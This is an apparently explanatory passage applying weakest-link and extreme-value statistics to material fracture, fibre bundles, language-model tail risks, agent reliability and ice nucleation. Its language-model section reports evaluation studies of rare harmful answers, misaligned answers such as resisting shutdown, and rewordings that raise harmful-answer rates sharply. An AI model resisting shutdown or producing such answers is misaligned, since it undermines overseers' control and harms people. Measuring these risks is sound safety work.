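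σ_t = σ₀/(ln N)^(1/2),

and the whole survival law is

S(σ) = exp(−N e^(−(σ₀/σ)²)).

Phillip Duxbury, Paul Leath and Paul Beale derived this law, known as the DLB law, in the 1980s. It predicts that a network of 1,024 fuses a side is only 37 per cent weaker than one of 16 a side, though it has 4,096 times as many sites. The simulations matched the predicted decline unless the network was close to falling apart before loading. Some neighbouring cracks joined before the final break, which changed w₀ but left the distribution of crack widths exponential. *An intermediately-homogenized peridynamics approach to failure of microstructurally disordered materials* (2025) reports the same decline in strength with size in another kind of simulation, for samples without large cracks.

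The DLB law looks like neither fixed point, but it passes the fourth-power test exactly. Repeating the step brings it closer to the Gumbel law, but extremely slowly. Near the typical strength, the expected number of fatal cracks in a DLB sample varies as σ to the power 2 ln N. A sample of a million sites therefore resembles a Weibull material with a modulus of 28, and a sample of a trillion sites resembles one with a modulus of 55. The Gumbel law corresponds to an infinite modulus. In the RG of Györgyi and colleagues, a small move along the line of fixed points is marginal, so the modulus does not approach its final value at a steady exponential rate.

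Manzato and colleagues calculated how large a network must be before the Gumbel law is accurate. Let z be the distance from the mean in standard deviations, let ε be the tolerated relative error, and write x = πz/√6. Their result amounts to the condition

x²eˣ = −(4/3) ln(1 − ε) ln N.

For an error of 10 per cent at one standard deviation, the left side is 5.9, which makes ln N about 42 and N about 10¹⁸. A sheet with that many elements, each a micrometre across, would be a kilometre wide. At two standard deviations the left side is 86 and N is about 10²⁶⁴, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. By contrast, for the average of 3,000 exponentially distributed numbers, the Gaussian is accurate to 10 per cent out to about three standard deviations.

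### Extrapolating the low-strength tail

Engineers care most about the rare weak sample. They usually break a modest number of samples, fit a Weibull or Gumbel law to their strengths, and extrapolate to the stress at which, for example, one in a million would fail. Manzato and colleagues consider this dangerous. Convergence to an extreme-value law means only that the largest absolute error in the survival probability goes to zero as the samples grow. An absolute error of 0.001 hardly matters near the typical strength, but it makes a predicted failure rate of one in a million meaningless.

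The size of the possible mistake is easy to calculate for a DLB material with a million sites. Choose the Weibull and Gumbel laws that have the same typical strength as the DLB law and the same slope there. The chances of failure are then:

| Stress, as a share of typical strength | DLB law | Matched Weibull law | Matched Gumbel law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| 80% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
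| 50% | 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

At 90 per cent of the typical strength, 100 specimens are too few to distinguish these laws, but at half the typical strength the Gumbel law overestimates the failure rate by a factor of a trillion.

The mistake in this example is on the safe side, since it would only make the design unnecessarily heavy. A mixture of flaws can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose one specimen in 10,000 contains a large void from a manufacturing fault. A batch of 100 will almost certainly include no such specimen, so the fitted curve will not reflect the voids, even though they will cause nearly all failures at low stress.

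The tail depends on this material detail because different crack sizes cause failure at different levels of stress. A typical sample fails at a crack of a size that occurs about once per sample. A sample that fails at half the typical stress must contain a crack four times as long, and the number of such cracks depends on how the material formed. Repeating the RG step does not determine the tail, because each repetition describes a larger sample, not a rarer failure in a sample of fixed size.

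Extrapolation is safe if the fitted law and the true one have proportional failure probabilities as the stress goes to zero. The Weibull law meets this condition if the crack sizes follow a power law up to the largest cracks that matter. One cannot infer this from the strengths of typical samples and has to study the flaws themselves.

Data from real materials often do not distinguish between the Weibull and Gumbel-type laws. In *Statistical Models of Fracture*, Alava, Nukala and Zapperi show measurements on porous ceramics that a Gumbel-type law fits better than the Weibull law engineers usually assume. They recommend testing samples of several sizes, which is a better check than a straight line on a Weibull plot for one size. The strengths of a DLB material can appear to follow a Weibull law at any single size, but the apparent modulus will change with size.

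Bertalan and colleagues tried a more flexible fit, which raises each measured strength to the power −α, with α chosen from the data, and then fits a Gumbel law. With α = 2 this reproduces the DLB law exactly. To test the method, they fitted sets of 200 strengths drawn from more than 20,000 simulated ones and compared the extrapolations with the full set. It did better than a Weibull fit and remained reliable down to probabilities about a hundred times smaller than the 200 samples could show directly, though this is still well short of one in a million.

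### When damage accumulates before failure

Paper, granite, wood and antler bone crackle under load. Small cracks open and stop in many places before the final break, so the first local failure does not break the whole sample. Engineers call such materials quasi-brittle. Bertalan and colleagues asked whether the Weibull law could hold for a whole sample of such a material even if it held for each small piece.

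Let each of N = V/V₀ elements have a strength drawn from a Weibull law with modulus k, in units where the typical strength is 1. The weakest element fails at the stress where Nσᵏ = 1, which is

σ_min ≈ N^(−1/k).

The elements next to it usually have strengths near 1. If its failure multiplies the stress on them by a factor C, they fail in turn only if C N^(−1/k) is greater than 1, or

k > ln N / ln C.

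Bertalan and colleagues give the same condition without the constant ln C, requiring k to be at least about ln(V/V₀). Their article prints the strength of the weakest element as (V₀/V)ᵏ, which must be a misprint, because the survival law they start from gives the exponent 1/k, and only that exponent leads to their condition.

If a failed element raises the stress on its neighbours by half, so that C is 1.5, the weakest link controls samples of up to about 60 elements when k is 10, and up to about 190,000 when k is 30. With k = 3, as in mother-of-pearl, the limit is three elements. The argument is crude because it ignores the neighbours' own scatter and the way stress builds up around a growing crack. But C does not depend on sample size, so a large enough sample violates the condition for any fixed k, and in this sense the Weibull law is unstable under coarse-graining.

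The simulations support this conclusion. In fuse networks with k = 25, chosen high so that the change would be visible, the strengths followed the Weibull prediction in small networks and departed from it as the side length grew from 4 to 128. With k = 1.5 and k = 4, the distribution had already changed in the smallest networks and was consistent with the DLB law.

The likely reason is that failure now needs a whole row of weak elements. At a low stress σ, a crack must span about 1/σ² elements before it runs, and the chance that this many neighbours are all weaker than σ falls faster than any power of σ. This argument counts only one route to failure, so it gives a lower bound on the chance of failure, and a Weibull law could lie above that bound. The argument therefore does not rule out a Weibull law at large scales, although Bertalan and colleagues present it as a proof that does. The evidence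 against the Weibull law comes from the simulations.

These results are compatible with the success of the fourth-power test because the two concern different scales. A single element is too small to act as a link, because its failure need not spread, but a block much larger than the cracks that form before the final break can act as one. The DLB law satisfies the fourth-power rule at every size, so weakest-link scaling can hold from block to block even though no single element's strength determines a block's strength.

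It is less certain whether this happens at all levels of disorder. In *Size effects in statistical fracture* (2009), Alava, Nukala and Zapperi simulated networks with many very weak fuses and found that neither a Weibull law nor a modified Gumbel law described their strengths. They saw signs of a common limiting shape only in the larger networks.

Bertalan and colleagues also checked the rule k = 2n for brittle materials. They seeded fuse networks with cracks whose lengths followed a power law, with exponents from 2.5 to 9. The strengths followed a Weibull law, but its modulus was twice the exponent of the crack lengths at the highest load, just before failure. That exponent was always larger than the initial one, sometimes almost three times as large. They attribute some of the increase to cracks joining up and could not explain the rest. An engineer who measured every crack in an unloaded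 part and applied Griffith's criterion to each could therefore predict the wrong modulus, even for a material that fails with little warning.

### Sharing the load among fibres

Fibres in a rope share the load side by side, whereas each link of a chain carries all of it. When a fibre breaks, the others take over its share, and what happens next depends on how they divide it.

The simplest case is a bundle of N equally stiff fibres between two rigid plates, so that all intact fibres carry the same load. Let their strengths be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and stretch the bundle until each intact fibre carries a load x. A fraction x of the fibres has then broken, and the total load divided by the original number of fibres is

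x(1 − x).

This reaches its maximum of 1/4 at x = 1/2, so the bundle holds until half its fibres have broken. Sarkar and colleagues obtain the same value by following the successive rounds of breaking at a fixed load. In a bundle of 1,000 fibres, the weakest breaks at about 1/250 of the bundle's maximum load, and its loss makes practically no difference.

Henry Daniels showed in 1945 that the strength of such a bundle has a Gaussian distribution, whose mean stays above zero and whose scatter falls as 1/√N. Its strength behaves like an average, much as stiffness does. The bundle still breaks abruptly, but the load at which it breaks depends on the whole distribution of fibre strengths, not just on its lower tail.

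Weakest-link behaviour returns if the load of a broken fibre passes only to its nearest neighbours. Each break then makes another beside it more likely, and a short run of broken fibres acts as a crack. Alava and colleagues report that the average strength then falls as 1/ln N, so an infinitely large bundle would have no strength.

Some engineers have nevertheless fitted Weibull laws to the strengths of whole bundles. Weiss (2026), in *Strain-rate, temperature and size effects on the mechanical behavior of fiber bundles*, tested this in a model where fibres share the load equally and heat can break them before they reach their full strength. The fibres had a Weibull modulus of 8. If the weakest fibre determined the bundle's strength, increasing the number of fibres from 10 to 100,000 would reduce both the mean strength and its scatter by a factor of about 3. According to Weiss's fitted formulas,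 the mean fell by only 6 per cent, while the scatter fell about 70-fold.

Experiments on carbon-fibre bundles lie between these cases. Weiss cites measurements in which bundles of about 10,000 fibres had 60 to 80 per cent of the mean strength of 10-fibre bundles, and 20 to 65 per cent of the scatter. The apparent Weibull modulus also rose with the number of fibres, which is inconsistent with a weakest-fibre law. The mean fell more than in Weiss's model, perhaps because real fibres share their load less evenly.

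The scatter between samples is a good way to tell these cases apart. Sarkar and colleagues point out that a decline in average strength with size does not by itself show that large samples keep differing from one another. The laws above predict the following for a sample of N elements:

| Observable | Mean as N grows | Scatter relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | constant | falls as 1/√N |
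| Strength of a bundle with equal sharing | approaches a positive constant | falls as 1/√N |
| Strength with exponentially rare long cracks (DLB) | falls as 1/√(ln N) | falls as 1/ln N |
| Strength with power-law cracks (Weibull) | falls as N^(−1/k) | constant |

Only in the last case are two very large samples as different from each other, in relative terms, as two small ones.

### How large a flaw must be to matter

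Quasi-brittle materials tolerate small notches. Fracture engineers describe this with a formula due to Zdeněk Bažant, in which a notch of length a reduces the strength to

σ_c = K/(ξ + a)^(1/2).

Here K measures the material's resistance to cracking, and ξ is a length that the material's disorder adds to every notch. If a is much smaller than ξ, the notch hardly affects the strength. A notch a tenth as long as ξ lowers it by 5 per cent. If a is much larger than ξ, the formula becomes Griffith's. So ξ sets the size above which the description has to include an individual flaw.

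Earlier work, including that of Alava and colleagues, identified ξ with the size of the damage cloud that forms around a notch tip. Chouzouris and Dias measured the two lengths separately. They simulated fuse networks of 128 cells a side, with notches up to 32 cells long and thresholds drawn from Weibull distributions, using 2,000 networks for each combination. They defined the disorder d as 1/k.

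The size of the cloud grew roughly in proportion to d over a wide range, while the part of ξ that depends on disorder grew as d^(1.34 ± 0.02). Doubling the disorder therefore roughly doubles the size of the cloud but multiplies this part of ξ by 2.5, so the two lengths cannot be the same. Chouzouris and Dias then measured how far connected chains of burnt fuses had extended the notch just before the network failed. This extension grew as d^(1.33 ± 0.03), and at moderate and strong disorder it was also close to ξ.

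How far the damage is connected to the notch therefore seems to be a better coarse variable for predicting strength than the average density of damage nearby, which does not record those connections. Chouzouris and Dias note that matching exponents do not prove that the connected cracks cause the size effect, and that they have not tried other kinds of disorder.

They also found that a simple averaging formula with no adjustable constants predicts the strength of networks without a notch fairly well over more than a hundredfold range of disorder. Up to a constant factor, it is the formula for an equal-sharing bundle whose fibre strengths follow a power law. For k = 1 it gives the factor of 1/4 found above. But the formula does not contain the size of the network, and all these simulations used a single size, so they do not show whether the formula would hold in much larger networks, where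 the DLB law predicts a slow decline in strength.

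## Neural networks: failures set by the worst input or the worst step

A language model's answers form a chain if its developer needs every one to be harmless, so that one bad answer among billions counts as a failure. The steps of a long job also form a chain if every step has to succeed. Weakest-link statistics apply only if a single failure is enough to break the chain and the links fail independently. Answers to randomly drawn queries come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but the steps of a long job often do not.

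### The worst of many queries

Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same query may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. They use a sample of far fewer than n queries to forecast the largest p among n queries.

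Think of −ln p as the strength of a query. It is 13.8 when p is one in a million, and it falls to zero as the behaviour becomes certain. Suppose that the share of queries with a strength below x is c xᵏ for small x. The weakest of n queries then has a strength of about

−ln pₙ = (cn)^(−1/k),

where pₙ is the largest of the n elicitation probabilities. This is the size effect of the Weibull law, with k as the Weibull modulus. Jones and colleagues write it with one more logarithm. They give each query the score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, which means that

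ln P(score > ψ) = ln c − kψ

for large ψ. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 a p of 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in n then divides the strength by 1.5, so k is 5.7. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further factor of ten gives a p of 0.2 per cent for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7 per cent for the worst of 100,000. But ten values determine an exponent only to within about a third, and that uncertainty alone means the last figure could be anywhere between 0.7 and 6 per cent.

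For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues computed the probability p that each of four Claude models would answer a given query with one particular harmful sentence. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the largest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In a second experiment, they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that set a model's role, and p was the probability that the model would choose a misaligned answer, such as resisting a shutdown, to a multiple-choice question.

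They compared the Gumbel tail with a fit to the bulk, a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in the sample. The typical errors, as factors by which a forecast was too high or too low, were:

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Fit to the bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence: largest p | 47 | 230 |
| Harmful sentence: chance of at least one such answer | 19 | 330 |
| Harmful keyword: share of queries with p above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
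| Misaligned answer: largest p | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned answer: share of system prompts with p above one half | 11 | 12,500 |

As with the strength of materials, a good description of typical samples is little help in predicting the tail. More data did not help the fit to the bulk. For harmful keywords, its typical error grew from a factor of about 2,000 with 100 queries to about 11,000 with 1,000, while the error of the tail fit shrank slightly. Part of that growth may come from the test itself, because Jones and colleagues forecast only behaviour too rare to appear in the sample, so larger samples left only rarer behaviour to forecast. The fit to the bulk also tended to err on the dangerous side, underestimating the largest p for harmful sentences 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel tail.

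### Where the Gumbel forecasts fail

An average error of 47-fold is still large. The forecasts of the largest p came within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote full answers, and they counted how many contained the key information. In some cases, only the larger set contained a query with p above one half. The forecasts predicted this three times out of four. For scores that combined ten multiple-choice questions, mostly by averaging, the Gumbel tail was about as accurate as the fit to the bulk.

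A further test used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries. The forecasts tended to be too high, especially when they extrapolated further. A rising k would have this effect. In the fracture model with exponentially rare long cracks, the apparent modulus grows with sample size, so a modulus fitted to small samples makes large ones seem weaker than they are. The formula also implies that p approaches 1 as n grows, which is wrong for any model that always keeps some chance of refusing. Nobody has tested either explanation on these data.

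The experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with "only slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". The fracture results give reason to doubt this. A billion queries is six factors of ten beyond 1,000, and a line that is straight over two or three factors of ten may not stay straight over six more. A rare kind of query could also make the forecast wrong, as rare voids do with forecasts of strength. If one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works, a sample of 1,000 will probably miss it.

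The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to the model, and that people may start using it in new settings. Adaptive attackers make this problem different from the fracture of a steel part, where no one is searching for the largest crack.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied how often a single query produces a harmful answer. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to get round the models' safety training, and had another model judge the answers. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.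 For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3 to 18 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 per cent but rose to only 64 per cent, so the greedy results did not show which of the two models would answer more requests harmfully under repeated sampling.

These chains satisfy the weakest-link assumptions by construction, because the answers are independent draws and one harmful answer is enough. The judge's accuracy is less certain. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63 per cent of safe requests would appear to produce a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B shows that this judge cannot wrongly flag answers that often for every model.

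Rewording a request changed p by orders of magnitude. One request to Phi-4 had an estimated p of about one in a million as originally worded, but 19 per cent in the worst of 25 paraphrases. An estimate from one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles a topic.

Angell and colleagues then forecast the worst case from the paraphrases, 7,725 in all. They estimated p for 30 per cent of them and used the result to predict the rest. If F(τ) is the share of evaluated queries with p no greater than τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

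1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The predictions agreed well with the held-out queries at a range of thresholds, though Angell and colleagues show this only in a plot and don't report a numerical error.

This test was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues. It split the paraphrases at random, so almost every request had wordings in both groups, and the "unseen" queries were new wordings of familiar requests. It also used no fitted tail. For any threshold above the highest p in the evaluation set, F is 1, so the formula predicts zero chance that the worst of the 5,400 held-out queries exceeds it. For a threshold just below that p, the predicted chance is 90 per cent. The result supports the weakest-link formula for independent queries, but it does not test extrapolation into the tail.

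### When every step must succeed

An agent is a program that lets a language model act repeatedly, for instance by writing code, running it and reading the result. If a job has N steps, each step succeeds with probability s, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of success is sᴺ. If s is 99.9 per cent, the job succeeds 90 per cent of the time with 100 steps, 37 per cent with 1,000 and 0.005 per cent with 10,000. To succeed 90 per cent of the time with 1,000 steps, the agent would have to fail a tenth as often at each step.

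Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail in this way. He used data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and tried AI agents on the same tasks. Ord assumed a constant hazard, a fixed chance of failing in each minute of work, where a minute means a minute of a skilled person's time. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

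S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where T is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, just as joining two equal chains squares the chance of survival.

METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. In Ord's model this is T, the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 T, the 99 per cent horizon T/69 and the 99.9 per cent horizon about T/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.32 given the noise. His curve, which has one adjustable constant, fitted about as well as METR's, which has two.

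### Constant or changing hazard

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted the curve exp(−(t/τ)^g). Here τ sets the time scale and g sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if g is 1 and falls as the task goes on if g is lower. Every agent had a g below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had about 0.37. With g at 0.6, the 99 per cent horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50 per cent horizon, compared with 1/69 under a constant hazard.

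METR's curve fits equally well, but its 99 per cent horizon is about 20 times as long as the new curve's. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain". Engineers face the same difficulty when they extrapolate the strength of materials.

A falling curve does not show that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have one of 1,000 minutes, and that each task's hazard is constant. The average success rate is 47 per cent for tasks of 100 minutes. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, the rate at 200 minutes would be 47 per cent squared, or 22 per cent. In this mixture it is 44 per cent, because nearly all the successes come from the tasks with the longer half-life. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that any curve of METR's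 form that declines gradually enough can come from tasks with constant hazards, and also from tasks whose hazards rise.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Suppose the agent completes a task of difficulty Z and length t with probability exp(−Z t^g), where g now describes a single task. Two runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z t^g), which is also the chance of one success on an equally difficult task 2^(1/g) times as long. If the hazard is constant (g = 1), requiring two successes lowers the probability of success as much as doubling the task's length. If the hazard rises during the task (g > 1), requiring two successes lowers it less than doubling the length does.

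Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data. In the older one, all five of the strongest agents showed a rising hazard when he compared only runs started at different times. For Claude Opus 4.5, requiring two successes lowered the chance of success as much as making the task 1.35 times as long. In the newer release, only three of five agents showed a rising hazard in this comparison. When he used only tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, none of the ten strongest agents showed a clearly rising hazard. In Zhao's main analyses, no agent in either release showed a clearly falling hazard.

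The evidence for a falling hazard is therefore weak, and the evidence for a rising one depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. Zhao must assume that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, and that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on longer. If difficulty grew faster than the time humans take to complete a task, the data would look the same as if the hazard were rising.

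The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of how many steps it has. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult 228 of METR's tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If the hazard were constant per minute of human time, however, an agent that completed 90 per cent of 3-minute tasks would complete only 35 per cent of 30-minute ones.

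For recent agents, the gap between horizons is also wider than Ord's first model allows. Zhao's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 11 hours and implies an 80 per cent horizon of little more than one hour, which is about a tenth as long, whereas Ord's model predicts a third. But these estimates are uncertain because there are few long tasks to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model's 50 per cent horizon. The times people take to do the tasks are uncertain too. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but would hardly affect how fast they double.

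Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities of public models are getting harder to measure. If Claude Opus 4.6 can complete 11-hour tasks half the time, as estimated, a constant hazard implies that it would be 99 per cent reliable on tasks of about 10 minutes. If the hazard instead falls during a task, with g at 0.6, it would be that reliable only on tasks of about half a minute.

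### Shared weaknesses, repairs and tolerable errors

The same weights produce every step, so a weakness that causes one failure is likely to cause others. Suppose an agent never fails on 99 per cent of jobs but fails at one step in ten on the rest. Its average success rate per step is 99.9 per cent. If failures were independent, it would have a 37 per cent chance of completing a 1,000-step job, but it completes 99 per cent of such jobs. Correlation between failures can therefore make long jobs much more likely to succeed than they would be if failures were independent at the same average rate. It also makes retries less useful, because a job that fails once will probably fail again.

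Repeated runs of the same task are strongly correlated in METR's data. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that an agent's runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed about 60 per cent of the time. Likely causes are shared weights and differences in difficulty that human time does not capture. Both are closer to a batch of chains in which a few are made from bad steel than to load sharing, because a failed step does not put more strain on the others.

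Compounding errors act like load sharing. If an agent builds on a wrong result, its next step is more likely to fail, much as a broken fibre overloads its nearest neighbours. This kind of load sharing preserves weakest-link behaviour, since one early error can spread through the rest of the job. It would also make the hazard rise during a task, and Zhao offers compounding errors as one explanation for his results.

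Repair works differently, because it corrects a failed step before the final result depends on it. If an agent fails at one step in 1,000 but notices and corrects nine failures out of ten, its effective failure rate is one in 10,000, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Its chance of success still declines exponentially with the number of steps, but the half-life is ten times as long. An agent that corrects a constant share of its mistakes would therefore also produce the exponential curve that Ord took as a sign of poor recovery from mistakes. METR's scores record only whether the task succeeded, not how many mistakes the agent corrected along the way.

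Some jobs can tolerate failed steps. If an agent labels 1,000 documents and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mislabelling each one, it makes no mistakes only 37 per cent of the time. But if five mistakes are acceptable, it succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. As with a bundle of fibres that share the load equally, the outcome depends on the proportion of failures, and larger jobs are more predictable. The resemblance is closer when other steps take over the work of a failed one, as when an agent cannot open one source and finds the same fact in another. A sequence in which each step needs the exact result of the last fails if any step fails.

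Zhao proposes separating these effects by running agents repeatedly on the opening part of a single task, cut off at several lengths, and deliberately inserting errors. If the failure rate rose after an inserted error, that would suggest that errors compound, while a return to the normal rate would suggest that the agent repairs them.

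## Nucleation and other rare fluctuations

Ice is more stable than liquid water below 0 °C, yet pure water can stay liquid down to about −38 °C, according to *Molecular mechanism of ice nucleation on feldspar* (2025). Such supercooled water is metastable, or stable against small disturbances but not against a large enough fluctuation. It freezes when the random motion of its molecules happens to arrange a few hundred of them as ice. Pure water has no permanent weak spot, unlike a pane of glass, which breaks at a scratch that was there before the load.

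### Why the average never freezes

Suppose we describe a sample of supercooled water only by its average density. A plot of its free energy against density has a shallow dip at the density of the liquid, a deeper dip at the density of ice, and a hump between them. Any small change in density raises the free energy, so the sample returns to its original density and, in this description, stays liquid forever.

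Adding thermal noise to the average density hardly helps. The typical energy of thermal motion is kT, where T is the temperature and k is now Boltzmann's constant. A cubic micrometre of water contains 33 billion molecules, so a hump of only 0.01 kT per molecule would total about 300 million kT. The chance of the whole volume crossing it at once is about e^(−300,000,000).

Real water avoids this by starting to freeze in one place, a process called nucleation. In the estimate below, the smallest crystal that can keep growing has about 250 molecules. A crystal of that size changes the average density of a droplet 10 micrometres across by about one part in a trillion.

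### The classical barrier

Classical nucleation theory treats the first crystal as a small sphere of ordinary ice with a sharp surface. Let Δg be the free energy released when a unit volume of water turns into ice, and γ the cost of a unit area of surface between them. A crystal of radius r then has a net cost of

W(r) = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³Δg.

As with Griffith's crack, the surface term dominates at small sizes and the other term at large ones. A small crystal lowers its free energy by melting, a large one by growing. The cost is highest where its derivative, 8πrγ − 4πr²Δg, is zero, which gives the critical radius

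r* = 2γ/Δg.

Putting this back into W gives the nucleation barrier,

W* = 16πγ³/(3Δg²).

Crystals of critical size occur with a probability proportional to exp(−W*/kT), so the number of crystals that form per unit volume and time is

J = A exp(−W*/kT).

The prefactor A depends on how many places a crystal can start, how fast molecules join it, and how often a crystal at the top of the barrier shrinks instead of growing.

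For water near −38 °C, round values are 0.025 joules per square metre for γ and 40 million joules per cubic metre for Δg. If γ stays fixed and Δg is proportional to the number of degrees below freezing, the theory gives:

| Temperature | Critical radius | Molecules in the critical crystal | Barrier | exp(−W*/kT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −38 °C | 1.25 nm | 250 | 50 kT | 10⁻²² |
| −30 °C | 1.6 nm | 510 | 78 kT | 10⁻³⁴ |
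| −20 °C | 2.4 nm | 1,700 | 170 kT | 10⁻⁷³ |
| −10 °C | 4.8 nm | 14,000 | 650 kT | 10⁻²⁸³ |

The exponential makes the rate extremely sensitive to γ. With a barrier of 50 kT, increasing the surface tension by 10 per cent multiplies the barrier by 1.1³, to 67 kT, and lowers the rate about 15 million-fold. Reducing Δg by 10 per cent lowers the rate about 120,000-fold. Beneduce, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *A Falsifiability Test for Classical Nucleation Theory*, note that γ is very difficult to measure under the conditions where pure liquids crystallize.

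Crystals start independently of one another, so the chance that a volume V is still entirely liquid after a time t is exp(−JVt). This is the weakest-link law again, except that doubling the time has the same effect as doubling the volume. *Heterogeneous ice nucleation with TIP4P/Ice* (2026) describes simulations of water on a slightly stretched ice surface at 244 K (−29 °C). The energy stayed level for a while, then dropped suddenly when a crystal formed and grew. At higher temperatures, the water did not freeze within the few hundred nanoseconds that the simulations could cover.

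The freezing temperature of pure water therefore depends only weakly on the size of the sample and the length of the wait. A drop one centimetre across has a billion times the volume of a 10-micrometre droplet, but by the estimate above it would freeze only about 6 or 7 degrees warmer. This may be why sources give slightly different limits. *Flash Freeze–Thaw Phenomenon in Sprayed Evaporating Micrometer Droplets* (2026) puts the limit for pure water at 240 K, or −33 °C.

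### Surfaces and impurities

Water in a puddle or a cloud usually freezes well above −38 °C because ice starts on a foreign surface, which is called heterogeneous nucleation. The crystal is then a cap on the surface, like a drop on a table. Let θ be the contact angle, the angle at the edge of the cap measured through the ice. The curved top has an area of 2πr²(1 − cos θ) and costs γ per unit area. The flat base has an area of πr² sin²θ, and the balance of surface tensions at the edge implies that covering it with ice saves γ cos θ per unit area. The total surface cost is therefore 4πr²γ F(θ), where

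F(θ) = (2 + cos θ)(1 − cos θ)²/4.

The volume of the cap is also F(θ) times that of a full sphere. Both terms in W shrink by the same factor, so the critical radius stays at 2γ/Δg and the barrier is multiplied by F(θ). F is 0.5 at a contact angle of 90 degrees, 0.156 at 60 degrees and 0.013 at 30 degrees.

A contact angle of 60 degrees thus lowers a barrier of 50 kT to about 8 kT. If the prefactors per molecule are equal, this makes nucleation 2 × 10¹⁸ times as likely for each molecule at the surface as for one in the bulk. A dust grain one micrometre across touches about 30 million water molecules, so at −38 °C it would start ice crystals as often as two litres of pure water. In practice the water would freeze long before it got that cold, because the barrier on such a surface falls to 50 kT at about −14 °C.

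The feldspar study used simulations to find out what makes a surface good at nucleating ice. Feldspar is the most abundant mineral in the Earth's crust, and its grains are among the main particles on which ice forms in the atmosphere. Only one of its crystal faces, (110), arranges the adjacent water much as ice would. A single contact angle for the whole mineral would therefore average over faces that differ greatly.

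Dissolved impurities can also lower the barrier. Ettori, Mandal and Quigley (2024), in *Low temperature nucleation rate calculations using the N-Fold way*, studied a two-dimensional Ising model whose spins mostly pointed against a weak field. They replaced a few per cent of the spins with neutral impurities that do not interact with their neighbours. At low temperature, mobile impurities gathered at the edge of a growing cluster and considerably reduced its surface tension, while impurities fixed at random positions had less effect.

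Fixed impurities make some parts of a sample nucleate faster than others. Ettori and colleagues show that the rate for a large sample is the average of the rates of its parts. If one part in a thousand nucleates a million times as fast as the rest, the average is about a thousand times the typical rate.

### Simulating an event that almost never happens

When the barrier is high, an ordinary simulation would take far too long to produce a nucleus, so physicists divide the climb into short stages. In forward flux sampling, they first measure how often clusters reach a modest size. They then start many new runs from saved copies of those clusters, measure the share that grow to the next size before shrinking back, and repeat this from each new size. The nucleation rate is the initial frequency multiplied by all these shares. Fifty stages that each succeed 1 time in 100 give a factor of 10⁻¹⁰⁰,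 though no single stage is hard to simulate. In umbrella sampling, physicists confine the cluster to one narrow range of sizes at a time, measure how long it spends at each size, and join the results from overlapping ranges into a curve of free energy against size. Ettori and colleagues reached a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in the model's units, and the two methods agreed except when the impurities moved slowly.

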